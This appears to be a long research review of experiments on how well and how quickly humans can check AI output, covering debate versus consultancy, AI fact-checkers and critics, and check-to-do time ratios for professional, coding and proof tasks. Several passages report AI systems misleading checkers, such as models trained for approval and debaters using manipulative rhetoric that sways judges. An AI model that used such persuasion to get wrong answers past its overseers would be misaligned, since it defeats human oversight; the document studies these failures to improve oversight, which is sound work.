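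The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. The 106 participants were freelancers who had done a trial version of the task. For each of 48 questions, they gave a first estimate of which answer was right, read the AI system's answer and argument, gave a second estimate, searched the web for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. They knew that the AI system was usually but not always right. Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to also receive a list of suggested research questions that the AI system had written to help people check its answer.

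The participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, scored 73% on average. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

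The AI system's answers were right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted all of them unread would have scored at least as well as these participants did after about 16 hours of research each. The participants' accuracy alone doesn't show whether they accepted almost everything, because a checker who caught half of the AI system's mistakes and wrongly rejected 18% of its correct answers would also score 74%.

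After their research, participants in both groups were on average more confident in the AI system's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirms one detail of a wrong argument may then trust its conclusion. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was still of some use.

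On the exponential detection curve, more time never makes a checker less likely to catch a fault. But a checker who starts out believing a wrong answer and collects support for it might become less likely to catch the error with every minute. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether extra time helps or hurts people whose first belief is wrong. Their own study comes close, since it collected estimates before and after the search, but it did not require anyone to stop after five minutes or continue for an hour.

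Pay may have mattered here too, although the evidence is mixed. The first 67 people to finish earned $17.50 a question whether or not they were right, and they scored 72% with suggestions and 74% without. The remaining 39 earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and were told they could search for longer than 20 minutes, though few did. They scored 75% with suggestions and 74% without. Recchia and colleagues can't tell what made the difference, because the instructions changed along with the pay and the second wave was small. In their first experiment, a possible bonus of £6 had no detectable effect.

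### From one time limit to a curve

An experiment with a single time limit measures one point on a detection curve, which is not enough to work out how long a check must take to reach a chosen miss rate. The uncertainty is wide in the programming experiment, where checkers missed 29.6% of wrong programs in about nine minutes before training and 47.9% in about 9.3 minutes after it. The table gives the minutes needed per program to reach a 10% miss rate under each of the three curve shapes that Lijo's model used earlier. The figures are based on the assumptions that the curve passes through the measured point and that a checker with no time accepts everything.

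| How the rate of finding faults changes with time | Minutes needed, before training | Minutes needed, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (Weibull, shape 2) | 12 | 16 |
| Stays constant (exponential) | 17 | 29 |
| Falls (Weibull, shape 0.5) | 32 | 91 |

For 1,000 programs from the untrained model, the first and last rows differ by about 330 person-hours. All three curves fit the measurement equally well.

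A second time limit would help choose between them. If checkers had only three minutes, the three curves for the untrained model would predict miss rates of 87%, 67% and 50%. With 100 wrong programs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, small enough to separate these predictions in most cases. Estimating the whole curve would take at least three or four widely spaced limits, such as one, three, ten and thirty minutes. Each limit must also include correct programs, because checkers with more time may raise more false alarms.

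The limits also have to be assigned at random, so that neither the checker's skill nor the artifact's difficulty depends on the time allowed. None of the experiments above did this. Parrish and colleagues varied the time in their pilot by round and by question, not at random. In the main part of their first study, they gave every worker the same 90 seconds and varied the order of the three conditions. Wen and colleagues assigned problems to checkers at random but used one limit for each task. Recchia and colleagues assigned the research suggestions at random but asked everyone to aim for about 20 minutes.

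Researchers analysing such an experiment should group the results by the time people were allowed. Grouping by time used would bring back the problem Parrish and colleagues had, since people spend longer on questions they find hard. The time used still matters for calculating the total labour. If people who are allowed ten minutes stop after six on average, a thousand checks take 100 person-hours rather than 167.

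Guessing needs a correction that depends on the number of options. On a question with m options, a reader who scores a and guesses whenever they don't know the answer knows a share

$$s = \frac{a - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

of the answers. A score of 70% means that the reader knew 40% of the answers if there were two options and 60% if there were four. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly, which was not true of the checkers whom the trained model misled. When a generator can push people towards a particular wrong answer, researchers should report the miss rate and false-alarm rate directly.

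Finally, a curve measured up to ten minutes can't show how many faults a checker would never find. Suppose checkers can see only 80% of the faults in a set of programs. They might miss 30% in nine minutes and 22% in half an hour, but they would always miss at least 20%. To detect this limit, researchers would have to give some checkers far more time than they expect to be useful, and none of these experiments gave anyone as much as an hour on a single answer.

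## Experiments that give checkers help

A checker who can't have more time may still catch more faults with help. An AI system or a second expert can argue the other side, look up sources or list suspected faults. This help may reduce the time a check takes, the number of errors missed, both or neither. Most experiments report errors carefully but give little information about time, so readers often have to estimate effort from transcript length or the number of ratings per hour.

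### Two debaters or one adviser

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges hard QuALITY questions but not the story the questions were about. Two debaters who had read the story each defended an answer, one right and one wrong. Each could write up to 750 characters a turn, including 250 characters of verified quotations. The 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges.

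The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert defends one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants defending the wrong answer convinced them 40% of the time. If half of the consultants defended the right answer, judges must also have rejected it in about 12% of those cases.

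Nobody timed the judges, who could stop whenever they liked. Their score depended on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. Raising that probability from 80% to 83% offset the penalty for about one round. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0, so Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long. The difference in reading was smaller, because debaters wrote more per round. By the reported averages, a debate contained about 3,600 characters of argument and a consultancy about 4,000.

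A debate or consultancy ran to about 1,000 words, which took about four minutes to read, compared with 21 minutes for a whole story. But the debaters had to read the story and write their arguments, so debate saves labour overall only if AI systems do the debating. When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it argued badly for wrong answers.

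In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models made human judges more accurate. A later version of GPT-4 wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model picked the one predicted to be most persuasive. The 21 human judges, selected from 30, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and two answers.

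Debate cut errors from 22% to 12% with no extra reading, since both kinds of transcript had a limit of 900 words. Judges made 6,476 judgments in more than 1,000 hours, which is at least nine minutes each if the hours cover all of them. Reading 900 words takes about four minutes, so they probably spent more time weighing the arguments and explaining their verdicts than reading. Some judges could also question the debaters between rounds, but this extra effort did not make them more accurate.

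The judges' confidence was useful for deciding where to spend more time. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An overseer could accept those verdicts and have someone read the full story for the rest, which would add about seven minutes per question on average.

Parrish and colleagues had found no such benefit, perhaps because their judges could search the story themselves. Judges who can't see the story depend on what the debaters show them, and much of the benefit may come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

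The tests with AI judges are also relevant to Wen's finding that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to win approval. As the AI systems became more persuasive, the AI judges became less accurate with a single consultant and more accurate with two debaters. Khan and colleagues did not vary persuasiveness with human judges, and they warn that their debaters came from models trained to be honest.

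### People who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which people already have opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science fiction story. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited as judges 34 people who shared the scientific mainstream's views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and rated it again. The debaters and consultants used and cited reference sources.

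Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, or roughly 0.6 points per minute. Over 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a gap that could be due to chance.

Consultancy did harm mainly when the consultant was wrong. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge switched in half of them. Across all sessions, judges accepted 63% of the consultants' wrong answers and rejected 16% of their right ones.

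These rates also show how much the result depends on consultants being wrong half the time. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant who was right more often, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, that figure is about 86%. The 50% rate is a deliberate worst case, chosen because a generator might be dishonest exactly when it matters. If an AI system is usually right, consultancy could well help judges more than debate.

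### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped people decide whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual online workers were right 75.1% of the time.

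The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and people did better. The researchers therefore used these sentences to test giving people help, with ten groups of about 72 people. The table shows how often people rated the sentences correctly. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
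|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the verdict and reasoning made people much more accurate when the fact-checker was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People shown two opposing AI arguments, similar to a one-round debate, were 64.9% accurate, no better than people with no help. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody had trained the fact-checker to argue both sides, and that this display had twice as much text as the next longest.

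Every form of help made people slower. Search results alone took the longest, although they didn't improve accuracy. The time that quotations added can be estimated only roughly. Raters without help in the first wave of the study completed 25.2 ratings an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. A later group with search results and quotations completed 14.8 an hour, or one every 4.1 minutes. If the help caused all of that difference, it raised accuracy by six points and added 1.7 minutes per rating, a gain of about 3.6 points per added minute. The later group rated only harder sentences, which probably explains part of the difference, so the true gain per minute may be higher.

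In the first wave, five or six unaided raters voting together scored 71.3% on the same 280 sentences, slightly less than one rater with quotations, and took three times as much rater time. The comparison is inexact because the two results come from different waves of the study.

By the third wave the raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy on these sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A bonus equal to their hourly rate had little effect on overall accuracy in the second wave.

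The largest reduction in human work came from choosing which sentences people checked. Accepting the AI fact-checker's verdict wherever it was confident left people 280 sentences to rate instead of 1,918, or 85% fewer. When unaided raters voted on those 280, accuracy over the whole set was 89.3%, compared with 80.6% when people voted on everything. Giving the raters quotations raised it to 91.3%. About three quarters of the remaining errors were in the sentences nobody read. The method depends on the fact-checker being less confident when it is wrong, so it would fail against a generator that could make the fact-checker confidently wrong. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to overstate the gain.

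### AI-written critiques

Christiano and Leike had in mind help in the form of critiques. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Jain and colleagues count this as a mixed result because the human-AI team did not outperform the AI alone.

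Later evidence on professional programmers is less encouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time, and felt no more confident. The AI reviews also redirected their attention, which might explain the result if the AI pointed mostly at minor problems. Counting all problems together would have made the AI reviews look useful despite the lack of improvement on serious ones.

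Critics can also waste a checker's time with false reports. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that AI agents found with bugs that maintainers had fixed. A validation step confirmed 84% of the AI findings that matched no known fix, so about one in six of those findings was a false report. The agents mostly reported local faults such as wrong arithmetic, whereas people more often found incomplete handling of inputs. A person and an AI critic might therefore find more kinds of fault together, provided the person also looks for faults the critic didn't list.

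The form of the report seems to matter as well. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that, among 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, reports were more likely to be valid when people had used AI to reproduce or diagnose the bug, but not when they had used it to write the report. This is a correlation, but it fits the results with quotations, since a checker can try the steps that reproduce a bug, while better prose only makes the claim easier to believe.

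Help can save a lot of time on narrow questions, such as whether a static analyser's warning is correct. Static analysers scan code for likely bugs, and many of their warnings are false. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), AI-written explanations cut the average time a reviewer needs to validate a warning from about ten minutes to about three. The best AI method judged 93% to 94% of warnings correctly. The time saved is worthwhile only if reviewers still catch the AI's wrong judgments, and persuasive explanations could make those harder to notice.

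### Minutes and errors side by side

The table collects the results. Error rates are the share of wrong verdicts, and "adviser" means a consultant who is wrong half the time.

| Form of help | Compared with | Minutes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | Human adviser | Not timed; a third fewer rounds | 26% → 16% |
| GPT-4 debaters (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 adviser | Not timed; similar rounds | 20% → 22%, could be chance |
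| More persuasive AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | AI adviser | Same word limit | 22% → 12% |
| AI debaters on COVID-19 claims (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues) | AI adviser | About 11 across both conditions | 40% → 30% |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | No help | Higher | 33% → 27% |
| The same plus reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | No help | Higher | 33% → 30%, could be chance |
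| People check only what the AI is unsure of (Jain and colleagues) | People check everything | 85% fewer ratings | 19% → 11% |
| AI-written code reviews (*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*) | No help | No saving | More minor faults found, no more serious ones |
| AI explanations of warnings (*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*) | Manual review | 10 → 3 | No rate for reviewers |

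Only one row has a measured drop in both columns, and in that row people leave most of the material unread. Debate appears to lower errors while taking a similar number of minutes, but only compared with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Compared with no help, quotations lowered errors but took more time.

### Rhetoric that moves judges

Debaters who want to win may use tricks that persuade a judge but have nothing to do with the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge one AI-written debate each. In every debate, one side accused the real culprit of a detective story and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side also used a manipulative style, which meant framing the case early so that later evidence would count for less, padding its argument, relying on faulty logic, or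 using impressive technical language. The honest side used these styles as often as the dishonest side.

Judges' choices shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and the study can't show that any style works better than another.

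Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six AI judges and regenerated it until at least one judge switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and an ordinary attempt might have a smaller effect. However, training an AI system to win debates also selects for whatever works on its judges. The study did not test whether training would produce such styles.

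The judges also found the task very hard. They were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average close to guessing. Speaking order may explain the gap, or some stories may have been harder, since there were only four stories and each kept the same order in every version. People who are close to guessing are easy to sway. The same influence, measured in log-odds, would lower accuracy from 84% to about 79% if only the dishonest side used it.

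A defender of debate can reply that the opponent never got to answer the manipulation. The researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns, so nobody pointed out the padding or the faulty logic, which is the opponent's job in debate. Some evidence suggests that pointing them out would help, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The defender can add that an honest debater may use the same styles, and that a judge with a single, dishonest adviser is probably worse off. The study didn't test that arrangement, but the COVID-19 experiment suggests how badly such a judge can do.

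The reply would be stronger if someone ran the experiment with an opponent free to respond. Until then, the fact that only 30% of people identified the manipulated side counts against it. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But better judges may be more likely to look at physical evidence, so the comparison does not show that telling people to focus on it would help.

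### Ten-minute tasks and week-long checks

Most of the judgments above took between two and fifteen minutes. Researchers often shrink the material to make this possible. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, used files cut to about 77 lines, partly by removing lines that called code in other files, so that people could review each one within ten minutes. Reading 77 lines in ten minutes is still about 460 lines an hour, more than twice the speed Kemerer and Paulk's results support, and a reviewer of a real change also has to find out what the other files do.

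Results from short tasks carry over best to long checks made up of many separate short judgments. A 40-hour week holds 240 ten-minute judgments. About 53 of them would be wrong at consultancy's 22% error rate, and about 29 at debate's 12%. The theorems about query counts avoid this accumulation of errors by assuming error-free judging, which none of these judges came close to.

Short experiments are a poor guide to tasks where the checker must first understand the whole artifact. Human debaters could settle a question about a story by quoting 3.5% of it, but they couldn't quote a step that is missing from a research plan. If a checker finds almost nothing until the third day, a ten-minute experiment ends before help could reveal any faults. People also learn the artifact as they work. Practice helped the fact-checking raters at least as much as quotations did, and made the quotations useless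 to them, so advice that is useful early in a long check might become a distraction a few days later.

Longer experiments are expensive. The 1,000 hours of judging that Khan and colleagues paid for would cover only 25 checks of 40 hours each. With 12 or 13 checks in each condition and a single verdict per check, even a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% could easily be due to chance. Planting 20 faults in each artifact would give about 250 chances to catch a fault in each condition, although faults in front of the same checker are not independent. Researchers could also log when each fault was found and see whether help speeds up the search, extends it to faults that unaided checkers never find, or does neither.

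## Tasks timed for both doing and checking

The studies in the last three sections measured how well people check, but hardly any also timed somebody doing the same task. The check-to-do ratio is the time it takes to check a piece of work divided by the time a skilled person takes to do it. If the ratio is well below 1, checking that kind of work is much faster than doing it at the sizes people meet in practice, regardless of what theorists can prove about growth rates.

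### What a fair comparison needs

The times for doing and checking must come from the same task. An organisation that times the writing of its hardest reports and the review of its easiest ones will underestimate how long review takes relative to writing.

The producer and the checker also need the same level of expertise for their times to be comparable. If a professor takes ten minutes to check a solution that took a student ten hours, the ratio of checking time to solving time is 1/60. But the professor might have solved the problem in an hour, which would make the ratio 1/6.

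Finally, someone else has to audit the results that the checker accepted, because a checker who accepts everything unread has a ratio of zero. An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows that faster work can contain more errors. They gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. Lijo divides the 6.8 minutes saved by the 13.9-point rise in wrong answers. On this task, using GPT-4 saved time overall only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 49 minutes.

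### Professional work: 404 minutes to do, 109 to review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals had based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, the professionals reported how long the work takes, and others in the occupation corrected the estimates, which averaged 404 minutes. To grade the results, experts from the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, some by people and some by AI models. Software logged how long each expert took the first time they graded a task, which averaged 109 minutes. The check-to-do ratio is therefore 109/404, or 0.27.

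When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it claimed that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. The Decoder noted that these figures count only the time and price of running the model. GPT-5 by itself was 90 times as fast, taking about 4.5 minutes per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues then worked out how long the task takes if an expert reviews the model's draft and does the whole job by hand when the draft falls short. Let M be the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's own working time, and w the chance that a grader prefers the model's draft to a professional's work. The average time is

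$$M + R + (1-w)H.$$

For GPT-5, w was 39%, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. An expert who instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough spends (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working unaided. The table gives the speed-ups for all four models timed.

| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Model time only | One draft, then redo by hand | New drafts until one passes |
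|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o wrote drafts faster than the others, but an expert who used it this way would have lost time. Under either method, drafts save time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. Since M is only a few minutes, this threshold is close to the check-to-do ratio, R/H. If a generator's work takes 27% as long to check as to do, the generator must succeed more than about 27% of the time to save time.

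Lijo points out that the result depends heavily on the assumption that an expert redoes every failed draft from scratch. If fixing a failed draft took no time, the speed-up would be 404/(4.5 + 109), or about 3.6. Better drafts could not raise the speed-up further while an expert reviews each one for 109 minutes. Instant drafts would raise it only to 3.7, which is 1 divided by the check-to-do ratio.

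All four models are from 2024 and 2025, and better ones should get closer to that cap. With GPT-5's drafting time and the same review time, a model that graders preferred 80% of the time would make an expert 2.1 times as fast with one draft and 2.8 times as fast with repeated drafts.

### What the 0.27 leaves out

Requiring experts to prefer the model's draft to a professional's work is a strict standard, since a slightly weaker draft may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 drafts that had lost. About 29% of the new ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", nearly half were acceptable but weaker, and 23% put the model's draft ahead. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the one-draft speed-up would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. But about 3% of the ratings were catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis,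 and the formula does not account for the added harm of accepting such a draft.

The calculation also assumes that a professional's own work needs no review. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes reviewing that work too, GPT-5's one-draft speed-up would rise to about 1.2 and Lijo's cap to about 4.5.

Both times are uncertain. The professionals reported the 404 minutes themselves, and another table in the paper gives the mean for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. The 109 minutes come from people ranking deliverables. They have more to read than someone checking one draft before sending it to a client, but they only have to decide which deliverable is better, while the person checking the draft has to find every fault that matters.

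The biggest gap is that nobody measured how many faults the graders overlooked. Two experts who compared the same deliverables agreed 71% of the time, so a different expert would often have disagreed with a verdict that took nearly two hours to reach. Some of that disagreement is about taste, since graders also considered style and layout.

The averages also don't show how the ratio changes with the size of the task, which a comparison with complexity theory would need. The 220 tasks ranged from half an hour to 100 hours. For the longest tasks, the ratio could be far below 0.27 if review time grows more slowly than working time, or higher if reviewers have to reconstruct most of the reasoning. The models' win rates fell as tasks got longer, so the benefit of using a draft probably also changes with size.

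### Developers timed with and without AI

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed sixteen experienced developers on 246 issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI tools, and they took 19% longer on those issues.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points. This error is a reason to distrust self-reported times in general, although the GDPval professionals were asked an easier question, how long familiar work usually takes.

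METR also labelled screen recordings of the developers at work and found that they spent about 9% of their time with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output. If an issue took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that work would account for about 11 of the 119 minutes. Even if it had taken no time, the developers would still have been about 8% slower than without AI. Other causes of the slowdown included writing prompts, waiting, and suggestions that led nowhere. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

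Those 11 minutes can't be used to calculate the ratio of checking time to doing time, because the AI tools wrote only part of each change, and the reviewer had planned the whole change and knew the project. Measuring the ratio would require a second developer of similar skill to review complete changes that they had not helped write.

Lijo reproduced METR's estimate from its public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the kind of average. METR's method estimates the typical proportional change per issue, which is 18.8%. Comparing total hours instead gives 24%, because times with AI were more spread out and the longest issues count for more in a total. By chance, the issues assigned to AI were ones the developers had expected to take longer (116 minutes on average, against 106). Without correcting for this, the increase in total hours is 34%.

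All of these numbers are imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. METR's 95% interval for the 18.8% estimate is 1.6% to 39%, while a method that Lijo considers safer for small groups gives −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. Each issue was done only once, with or without AI, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

The trial's closest measure to an audit is the time developers spent fixing a change after someone else had reviewed it. On the 230 issues with a record of this time, it averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it would mean that developers using AI left slightly more for others to catch.

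In a late-2025 follow-up, by contrast, developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, or 25% less by Lijo's comparison of total hours. There were only nine of them, and METR warned of selection bias because some developers no longer wanted to take part, or to submit certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most would understate its benefit. The original 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools and is weak evidence about current ones.

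### Ninety minutes for one proof

Mathematical proofs seem to be the best case for checking, because each step either follows or doesn't. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) collected 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had three AI models write solutions in steps. It kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Fifty-two annotators, 35 with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled each step correct or incorrect.

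A first grading took 90 minutes per solution on average, and review by other annotators added 63 minutes. The longest took up to four hours. The work took more than 500 hours in total. The annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and AI models, and they had the official solutions, which a checker of a new result would not have.

The first grading alone took nearly ten minutes per step, about 20 times the 30 seconds assumed for the 100,000-step derivation in the first section. The steps are not the same size, since a step in an olympiad solution can be a whole paragraph, while a formal step is a single inference. But an informal proof leaves the reader to fill in those small inferences, so the annotators had to confirm that every theorem's conditions held and that each "by a similar argument" really was similar.

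Pandit and colleagues did not time anyone solving the problems, so the ratio of solving time to checking time is unknown. More than half of the problems came from the IMO or its shortlist of candidate problems, and IMO contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each. Using 90 minutes as the solving time would give a ratio of about 1, but this is a poor estimate because many contestants fail to solve the harder problems in time, and the annotators were not contestants. Still, it suggests that checking a hard proof carefully doesn't always take much less time than finding one.

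### Why a model's success rate isn't a person's cost

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving for the AI models themselves. Each model labelled the steps of its own solutions. Its solve rate was the share of steps that the annotators had marked correct, and its verification rate was the share of its labels that matched theirs. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator it checks.

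A model that called every step correct would match the annotators on exactly the steps that were correct, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. A higher verification rate therefore shows only that the model did better than approving everything. A model can do that and still accept most of the incorrect steps. Over all 1,860 steps, 58% of which were correct, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right label 75% of the time but accepted 56% of the incorrect steps.

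Even a much better comparison between the two success rates would not measure how long a person takes to check a solution. A success rate is the share of cases a model gets right with whatever effort it happens to spend. A model might label in minutes a solution that takes a graduate 90 minutes to grade, and neither time can be calculated from the other.

A good AI checker may still save people time. GPT-5, the best in the test, accepted 21% of the incorrect steps and objected to 6% of the correct ones, so anyone relying on it must either tolerate those errors or read the proof anyway. Giving an AI checker more time to reason helped more than asking it repeatedly. A small open model's score, which combines both kinds of error, rose from 60 to 71 out of 100 with its longest reasoning setting, while majority votes over up to 16 quick attempts hardly improved it.

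### Two papers, both rejected

Research papers take longer to judge than competition proofs, and they have no official solution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and up to $3,000 of model usage for each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, and so knew the questions as well as anyone could, then graded the agent's papers as if for a major conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

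Kirgis and colleagues write that grading in this depth takes an expert days, which is why they could study only two papers, but they don't report hours. A few days would make the check-to-do ratio very low compared with the months the graders had spent on their own papers. But those months also enabled them to judge the agents' papers so thoroughly. One grader recognised that the agent's proposed method was already in the literature, and knew from his own work that the signals it had tried don't work. A checker who hadn't done the research would need much longer or would miss more.

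The agents also consulted AI reviewers throughout the project. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as hand-picked test cases and conclusions drawn from too few experiments. One external tool, though, recommended accepting early drafts.

This result doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise bad research, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the reviewers' accuracy, because both papers were bad. Without a good paper, the false-alarm rate can't be measured. Two papers are also too few to estimate the miss rate well. A reviewer who catches half of all bad papers would reject both a quarter of the time, and one who catches only 22% would do so about one time in twenty.

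The human verdicts have no independent check either. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers bad enough that this made no difference, and the graders' detailed objections support this view. The graders' knowledge and prior choices would matter more for a borderline paper. When two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

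### Ratios by type of task

The table lists the times from these studies and from two cases in earlier sections, the trial in which *BMJ* reviewers read papers with planted errors and the seL4 operating-system kernel. "Not measured" means that the study in that row did not measure the figure, though other studies may have.

| Task | Time to do | Time to check | Check-to-do ratio | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
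| Professional tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 min, self-reported | 109 min | 0.27 | Not measured |
| Software issues (METR, 2025) | Timed | Only the AI-written parts | Not measured | Not measured |
| Competition proofs (Pandit and colleagues) | Not measured | 90 min, plus 63 min of review | Not measured | Not measured |
| Machine-learning papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Months | Days | Not measured | Not measured |
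| Medical trial reports (*BMJ*) | Not measured | 109–117 min | Not measured | 67–71% of major errors |
| seL4 code, one careful reading | 2.2 person-years | About 44 hours, estimated | 0.01 | Perhaps nearly half of defects |
| seL4 code, formal proof | 2.2 person-years | 11 person-years | 5 | Close to zero for departures from the specification |

The two seL4 rows are for the same code. Both use 2,000 hours per person-year and exclude the work on tools. Their ratios differ by a factor of 500 because the two checks miss very different numbers of faults.

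The 0.27 ratio for professional work may depend just as much on the graders' miss rate, which is unknown. If they would have missed 30% of faults in their 109 minutes, and the simple exponential detection curve applies, cutting the miss rate to 3% would take about 317 minutes per task and raise the check-to-do ratio to 0.79.

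## Software when code costs less to write than to read

Many programmers no longer write their code by hand. In May 2026, AI systems supervised by one engineer, Jarred Sumner, took 11 days to rewrite Bun in another programming language. Bun runs JavaScript code and includes tools for building and testing it. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, the pace of a careful code review, one person would need about 1,300 to 2,700 hours to read that many lines, or roughly eight to fifteen months of full-time work.

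Sumner merged an even longer change, which added 1,009,272 lines. At their fastest, the AI systems wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take a person between three and six and a half hours to read.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says the AI work cost about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and reads 200 to 400 lines in that time, reading all 535,496 lines would cost $134,000 to $268,000, about as much as the AI work. Finding enough reviewers who knew Bun well would have been a bigger obstacle than the cost.

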